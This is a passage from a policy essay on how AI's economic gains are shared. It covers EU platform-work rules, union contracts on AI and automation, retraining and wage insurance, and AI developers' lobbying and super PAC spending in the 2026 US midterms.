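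Much of the Platform Work Directive's effect depends on each government. *A window of opportunity at risk* notes that earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, while the final text lets member states define the conditions. In August, Szabová (2026) reported in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that progress across the EU was slow, and expected the main Czech rules to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend it beyond platforms, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). A German call-centre worker whose shifts an algorithm assigns would therefore gain nothing from the law.

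Spain's 2021 law presuming that food couriers are employees suggests that such laws can work but that platforms will resist them. Deliveroo left the country within months, and Glovo kept using self-employed couriers until 2025. Couriers who became employees gained security, but some of Deliveroo's couriers lost their work.

### What unions have won

American unions have won stronger terms for workers than American legislators have. After a five-month strike in 2023, Hollywood's writers won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. An AI-written draft doesn't reduce the credit or rights of the writer who reworks it. Screen actors won the right to refuse a digital copy of themselves made for a production. If an actor who earns $1,200 a day agrees to a copy that saves five days of filming, the studio still owes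 her $6,000 for those days. The studio may save on sets and crew, but not on her pay, so the copy does little to weaken her position.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years. Their contract bars fully automated equipment and guarantees union jobs when ports add semi-automated cranes. They could win these terms because closing the ports stops trade at once, and importers have few other routes. Shipping customers, and eventually shoppers, pay part of the cost.

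The writers' contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June 2026, so both unions had to negotiate again after three years of rapid progress in AI. The dockworkers' contract runs until September 2030. A short contract lets a union respond to AI abilities that nobody foresaw, but it also lets employers renegotiate when they need the workers less. That could happen quickly, so the dockworkers probably have the better arrangement.

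Some unions accept automation in exchange for payments to the workers it displaces. In 2023, Las Vegas hotel workers won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. A cleaner with ten years at a hotel would receive $20,000. The hotel can still automate her job, but it will do so only if it saves more than it owes her. This rules out some changes that merely shift money from staff to owners.

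Few workers can copy these examples, since only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. A good contract also doesn't guarantee work. Television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, according to the writers' union. The main causes were the strike and studio cutbacks, which the new AI terms could not prevent.

### Retraining and wage insurance

The White House and a16z would rely mainly on training, and DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, also calls for help for workers to change occupation. Training could give a worker better job options elsewhere, which could raise her pay even if she stays in her current job. But a large randomised trial of the main US programmes found that access to publicly funded training did not clearly raise earnings within 30 months. Programmes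 that prepare people for specific jobs with local employers have done much better. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%.

Those programmes screened applicants carefully, so a government that offered places to everyone should expect weaker results. It would also have to guess which jobs people will still do as AI improves. A two-year course started in 2026 could prepare someone for work that software does by 2028.

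Wage insurance, one of Amodei's proposals, avoids that guess because people find their own new jobs. The United States tried it for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign competition, covering half of any drop in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below the age limit. Workers who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers estimate that extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the cost. Congress still let the wider programme close to new applicants in July 2022.

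The result is encouraging for people who can still find other work. But workers can't normally claim wage insurance if they resign, so it does little to help them negotiate pay. It also doesn't help graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

### Do protections favour insiders?

Economists have long worried that labour protections help people who have jobs at the expense of those who want one. A study of industrial robots in Germany by Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner (2021) supports part of this. They compared regions where industry had installed many robots with regions where it had installed few. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new service jobs offset the loss. Workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in different and better jobs. Young people bore most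 of the adjustment. Fewer entered manufacturing, and more went to university instead of starting an apprenticeship.

A ban on layoffs could produce the same result at the call centre. If 10% of the staff leave each year and the owner replaces none of them, 59 of the original 100 remain after five years. The owner gets nearly the whole saving without dismissing anyone. The union has protected all its members, but the people who would have filled the other 41 jobs lose out without knowing it.

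Unions have sometimes made this trade openly. In 1960, longshoremen on the American West Coast let employers mechanise the ports in return for about $29 million, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The agreement protected fully registered members but left out less senior and casual workers, who had expected to move up.

Still, the German study doesn't show that labour law caused the pattern, because every region it compared had the same national law. Young Americans in exposed occupations have fared much the same, although most US employers can dismiss people at will. Companies may value experience, or find it easier to leave a post empty than to break up a team. If so, weakening protection for older staff would make their jobs less secure without creating many openings for the young. Britain will partly narrow the divide from January 2027, when newcomers will gain protection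 against unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, though some employers may become more cautious about hiring them.

Supporters of sector-wide bargaining have a stronger reply. When unions and employers' associations set terms for a whole industry, those terms cover new hires as well as current staff, so a company can't undercut its rivals by paying newcomers less. The Hollywood and port agreements already work roughly this way. An OECD review in 2019 found that countries with coordinated bargaining tended to have higher employment, and better results for young people, than countries where each company bargained alone. These are correlations, and a minimum set too high could still discourage employers from hiring beginners.

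Benefits that follow people between employers would help too. Suppose the worker in the formula could earn 50 elsewhere but would lose health cover and pension rights worth 10, so her outside option is only 40. If she could take those benefits with her, her outside option would be 50 and her pay would rise from 62.5 to 70. Hollywood studios already pay into joint health and pension funds because writers and actors change employers often. In Sweden, employers pay around 0.3% of payroll into councils that help dismissed workers find new jobs. A call centre with 100 workers earning $40,000 each would pay $12,000 a year. The OECD reported in 2015 that about 85% of displaced Swedish workers found another job within a year.

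Neither measure requires employers to recruit. A sector agreement could, by letting them reduce staff through departures only if they hired one trainee for every three people who left. After five years the call centre would have about 71 staff instead of 59, around 15 of them newly trained. The owner would give up part of the saving to people who weren't union members when the agreement was made.

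Help of this kind is more urgent than new dismissal rules. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who left college in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. If AI is already eliminating entry-level jobs, people who graduate in 2027 could still earn less because of it in 2036.

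## Does lobbying decide the outcome?

Most policies that would spread the gains from AI need a law, a regulation or public money, and AI developers pay lobbyists and election groups to influence all of them. The effect of this spending is hard to measure, because a company also gets its way when officials already agree with it. Three older theories of business influence make different predictions, and enough has happened since 2024 to test them.

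### Three theories

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want. An industry can supply politicians with the votes and money they need, and in return it asks for subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products or help in keeping prices up. Stigler tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where trucks competed most directly with railways. If his theory holds for AI, the largest developers will win public money for compute and rules that hold back start-ups and open-weight models.

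Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains which groups manage to organise. Suppose a rule would move $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five developers. Each developer gains $200 million, which justifies a large lobbying budget. The customers lose $10 each, and even one who minds has little reason to campaign, because she benefits from others' efforts whether or not she joins in. Olson's theory predicts that developers and record companies will do better than scattered customers, authors and job-seekers. It also predicts strong resistance from small groups that bear a large cost, such as the neighbours of a planned data centre.

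The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands for *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010). He found that managers generally got the rules they wanted when few voters followed the subject, because politicians relied on managers' expertise. That advantage shrank once the public paid attention. By this theory, AI developers should win on technical standards and lose on issues voters care about, however much they spend.

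### Lobbying in Washington

Federal lobbying money pays for staff and outside firms who meet officials, supply information and suggest wording for bills. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. That total covers every issue Meta lobbies on, including child safety and privacy. Companies must list their topics but not how much they spent on each, so the amount Meta spent on AI is unknown.

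OpenAI and Anthropic have smaller budgets that are growing quickly. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives $3.53 million for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as before, and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Google spent about $6.5 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts their total at nearly $6 million. Part of the gap may be double counting, since an outside lobbying firm reports its fee and the client reports it again.

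Either figure is small for these companies. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, about as much as it took in every 22 minutes of that period. Anthropic and OpenAI told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Most voters will never hear of a change in procurement rules, but one could be worth billions of dollars to a developer.

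Gold also reports that AI developers are raising antitrust in Washington. They could want stricter enforcement against cloud owners and chip makers, which would lower developers' costs. They could also want permission to cooperate with one another, which would let them slow down together, as Amodei wants the industry to be able to do. Rivals who agree to delay their products normally risk being sued as a cartel. An exemption limited to safety could prevent an accident, but a loosely written one could help the same companies keep prices high, and few people outside the industry would read the wording.

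### Two rival networks

Money for elections goes mainly through two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and would let states keep their laws until Congress passes adequate ones. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

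In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit parent, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donation on elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

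The condition limits less than it seems to. Suppose a non-profit has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend half on research and half on elections. If Anthropic's gift pays for the research, the whole $10 million can go to elections without breaking the condition. The tracker in Citation Needed's *Networks* shows that by July Public First's three super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million, while the network had spent $20.8 million on races. Some of the difference may exist because groups report election spending faster than donations. The rest probably came through the non-profit, which does not have to name its donors.

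Leading the Future has a similar non-profit, Build American AI. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Published totals for AI election money range from $29 million to $140 million, mostly because they count different things. The $140 million figure comes from an AI influence network's own announcement, described in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The $29 million figure, from *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), covers only groups that favour the industry and leaves out non-profits. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) has the most complete count of super PAC spending, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate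 seats.

| Amount | What it covers | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million raised | Leading the Future and affiliates, as announced in April | Axios |
| $75.8 million raised | Its three super PACs, from filings up to July | Citation Needed |
| $50.7 million spent | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $29 million spent | Pro-industry groups only, up to late October | Rouhandeh |
| $79 million spent | All AI super PACs, up to 3 November | White |

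The announced $140 million may include pledges and gifts to the non-profit, which do not appear in the super PACs' filings. Leading the Future also passed $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so adding up the totals for the network's committees would count that $20 million twice.

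White's total includes $50.2 million that benefited Democrats and $28.8 million that benefited Republicans. This difference does not mean that the industry prefers Democrats, because an advertisement against one Democrat in a primary counts as help for the other Democrats, and the most expensive AI contest of the year was a Democratic primary.

AI money was also a modest share of election spending. Elon Musk spent an estimated $474 million, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). He owns an AI developer, but he was mainly trying to keep Congress Republican. He spent six times as much as all the AI super PACs combined, and Republicans lost both chambers.

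### The New York primary

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former software engineer who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran to replace the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores. The network said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the campaign against him would frighten other legislators away from regulating AI.

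Some of the advertising had little to do with AI policy. It criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts. He had left Palantir over that work, and one of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded the company. Such advertising was also common in Illinois, where Fortune (2026) found that AI and crypto groups' advertisements only occasionally mentioned their industries and focused mostly on opposing President Trump.

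Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million defending Bores by mid-June, and Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Estimates of the final total differ. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, and probably includes Larsen's money.

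Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who got 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had promised much the same regulation as Bores, but he also supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not. A commentator cited in an article on the site of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, thinks Lasher could do the industry more harm than Bores.

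The race does not show that Leading the Future's $8 million beat the $19 million AI groups spent for Bores, or that neither sum mattered. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future spent about $18 million against Bores's candidacy, almost as much as the AI groups spent for it.

The campaign may have had more effect on politicians who were not on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future warns legislators that the industry will target them if they regulate without consulting it, and Public First promises to defend them. If ten state legislators drop their bills because of what happened to Bores, Leading the Future will have spent its money well, even though the effect won't appear in any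 election result. But the fight also made Bores nationally known and, he told Sledge, drew attention to AI as an issue.

### November

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Earlier counts of AI money for Graham, at $4.1 million and $4.5 million, probably didn't include late filings.

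Smaller groups did no better in close Senate races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists losses in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas for Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. Public First, however, spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in Colorado, who lost. Groups could also lose seats that had looked safe. Leading the Future won all three of its first Republican primaries in March, and *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (Axios, 2026) describes the seats as all but guaranteed. One of its candidates that spring, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost in November.

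Some campaigners say that the industry's money backfired, but Democrats had a very good year everywhere, which could also explain the results. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, written by two organisers for In These Times, points to voters' anger about electricity bills and to candidates who won by attacking technology companies. Leading the Future seems to have feared that its spending would backfire, since it pulled back in the last weeks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026), Democrats did about four points better nationally than public information had suggested. A Republican who expected to win by three points could therefore have lost by one even if no voters were thinking about AI.

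High win rates are just as misleading. By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Suppose a group backs the favourite in 90 safe races, where favourites win 97% of the time, and picks a side in ten even contests. It will win about 92 of the 100 races even if its money has no effect.

The crypto industry's main network, Fairshake, reported exactly that rate in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Wins in safe general elections are therefore no evidence that the spending persuaded voters, though a donation to a certain winner may still buy gratitude. Primaries in safe seats are different, because few people vote, the candidates are often unknown and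 the winner may stay in Congress for decades.

### How researchers infer influence

Companies give money to politicians who already agree with them, so a vote in a donor's favour doesn't show that the money had any effect. Researchers try to separate the effect of the money from that prior agreement in several ways.

In an experiment published by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between members of Congress and local campaigners, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their office knew about the donations. This is strong evidence that money gives people access, but it does not show what they achieve with that access.

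In 2018 the same researchers combined 49 experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party to decide. That fits the AI networks' decision to spend most of their money before the end of summer, when most primaries are over.

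Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy companies is the most useful guide to lobbying itself. She collected data on all federal energy legislation and the industry's lobbying in 2007 and 2008, and modelled how much companies choose to spend to make a bill more or less likely to pass. Lobbying changed the chance of passage very little, yet the average return on the money was over 130%, because a law can be worth far more than companies spend on lobbying over it. If a company spends $1 million and raises the chance of a $1 billion benefit by 0.23 percentage points, it gains $2.3 million on average, a return of 130%, even though its lobbying almost never changes the outcome.

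Her estimate depends on the assumptions in her model, and AI policy is less settled than energy policy was. It also covers only bills that were introduced, so it leaves out any influence over which ideas become bills. In 2024, before the AI super PACs existed, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies might capture policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned industry money in universities, and nine mentioned the industry's control of information. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that counting votes and dollars misses much of what companies do to influence policy.

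### What developers sought and what they got

Comparing aims with results is a cruder method, but it covers the decisions that matter here.

| Decision | What most large developers wanted | Result | Voters' attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | A veto | A veto | Low |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No state law, or a light one | Published safety plans, no compulsory audits | Low |
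| Ban on state AI laws in Congress (2025) | A long ban | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | High |
| Executive order on state laws (December 2025) | Federal action against state rules | Threats of lawsuits and lost grants; state laws still apply | Moderate |
| EU rules for high-risk AI (2026) | Delay | Delay, but rules for general-purpose models stayed | Low |
| Chip exports to China | Nvidia wanted looser controls, Anthropic tighter ones | Looser in 2025, tighter in November 2026 | Low, but high among security officials |

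SB 1047 would have required safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Lobbying probably contributed to the veto, but several California Democrats in Congress and some prominent AI scientists also opposed the bill, and Newsom said that a law aimed only at large models could miss dangerous small ones. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, followed their emphasis on transparency. The industry as a whole had turned a demanding bill into a mild law, although many companies would have preferred none.

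Developers and investors suffered their clearest defeat in Congress, over the proposed ban on state AI laws. The White House and much of the industry supported the ban, but 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did several Republican governors, child-safety groups and country musicians worried about copies of their voices. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass it, through the annual defence bill, and failed. The December executive order needed the agreement of only a handful of people in the White House, instead of 60 senators, but it was limited to what the president could do alone and achieved less than legislation would have.

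American lobbying seems to be only part of the reason for the EU's delay. The US government did press for looser rules, but in July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The delay also did little for frontier developers, whose own obligations stayed in force.

Jensen Huang's access to President Trump has probably helped Nvidia, the company he runs, more than its lobbying budget, which was only $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling Chinese customers the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed that decision in July, after Huang had met Trump. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and Congress dropped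 the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had fought.

Smuggling made Nvidia's case harder to defend. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". On 8 December, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also campaigned against proposals to build tracking into its products, arguing that hackers could exploit it. The November 2026 rule on remote access went against Nvidia, but it also repealed most of the worldwide licensing plan that the company had attacked in January 2025.

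### Which theory fits best

Culpepper's theory explains most of this record. Few voters followed SB 1047, the contents of SB 53 or the European timetable, and developers did well on all three. They lost when they asked Congress to override the states, and again in local ballots on data centres. AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in Blue Rose Research polling reported by Rogelberg, although it had risen faster than any other. Electricity bills and jobs matter far more to most people, and politicians seem to lose votes over AI mainly when it affects one of these.

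Six cases are a small sample, and the ratings of attention are judgements made after the outcomes were known. Export controls also fit the pattern poorly, because few voters follow them and Culpepper would therefore expect Nvidia to have won more consistently. But security officials had their own expertise, and a rival company wanted the opposite outcome. Quiet politics favours business most when officials depend on companies for information and the industry agrees on what it wants.

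Stigler's theory fits less well, because the industry is divided. By Rogelberg's June count, groups favouring stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million. State laws exempt most start-ups, and nobody has won a rule that keeps AI prices high. Still, the November chip rule favours American hyperscalers over foreign cloud companies, much as Stigler would predict. A licensing system for frontier models could one day favour today's leading AI companies in the same way.

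Olson is best at explaining who takes part in lobbying. Record companies, dockworkers and the neighbours of data centres have organised around large, specific stakes. Graduates who never got an interview cannot tell which employer would have hired them, and no group in Washington represents them. That may be one reason Congress has debated state AI laws at length and barely discussed entry-level jobs.

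If Culpepper is right, developers will have the most influence over decisions made after press coverage has faded. Under the White House accord, the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Whoever drafts them will decide what an auditor must check, and will depend heavily on the six companies for technical advice.

### Remedies

One remedy is for Congress to require non-profits and shell companies that spend money on elections to name their large donors. Voters who saw an advertisement about immigration would then know if AI investors had paid for it. Opponents argue that disclosure exposes donors to harassment, and the Supreme Court protected a civil-rights group's membership list for that reason in 1958. A high reporting threshold, such as $10,000, would protect most ordinary donors. Disclosure bills have repeatedly failed in the Senate.

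Limits on donations would go further, but federal courts have held since 2010 that the Constitution bars the government from capping gifts to groups that spend independently of candidates. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap in 2024, and a federal judge blocked it the next year. Public funding avoids this problem by adding money instead of restricting it. New York City matches small local donations to city candidates eight to one, so a $10 gift is worth $90. Matching helps candidates without rich backers, at taxpayers' expense, but it would not have stopped either AI network from spending millions in Manhattan.

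Neither measure would do much about companies' influence over technical standards, which comes mainly from knowing more than officials do. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia now spend more than that on lobbying. A new office could tell members whether a proposed audit would find anything. But it would have to compete with developers for staff, and its experts might hope to work for those companies later.

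Governments could also pay someone to represent people who will never organise. Many American states already fund consumer advocates, who question electricity companies' requests to raise prices. A similar advocate for AI policy could help draft standards and argue for customers, workers or job-seekers. But those groups often disagree. A rule that made AI cheaper for customers could put a call-centre worker out of a job, and the advocate would have to choose which of them to represent.
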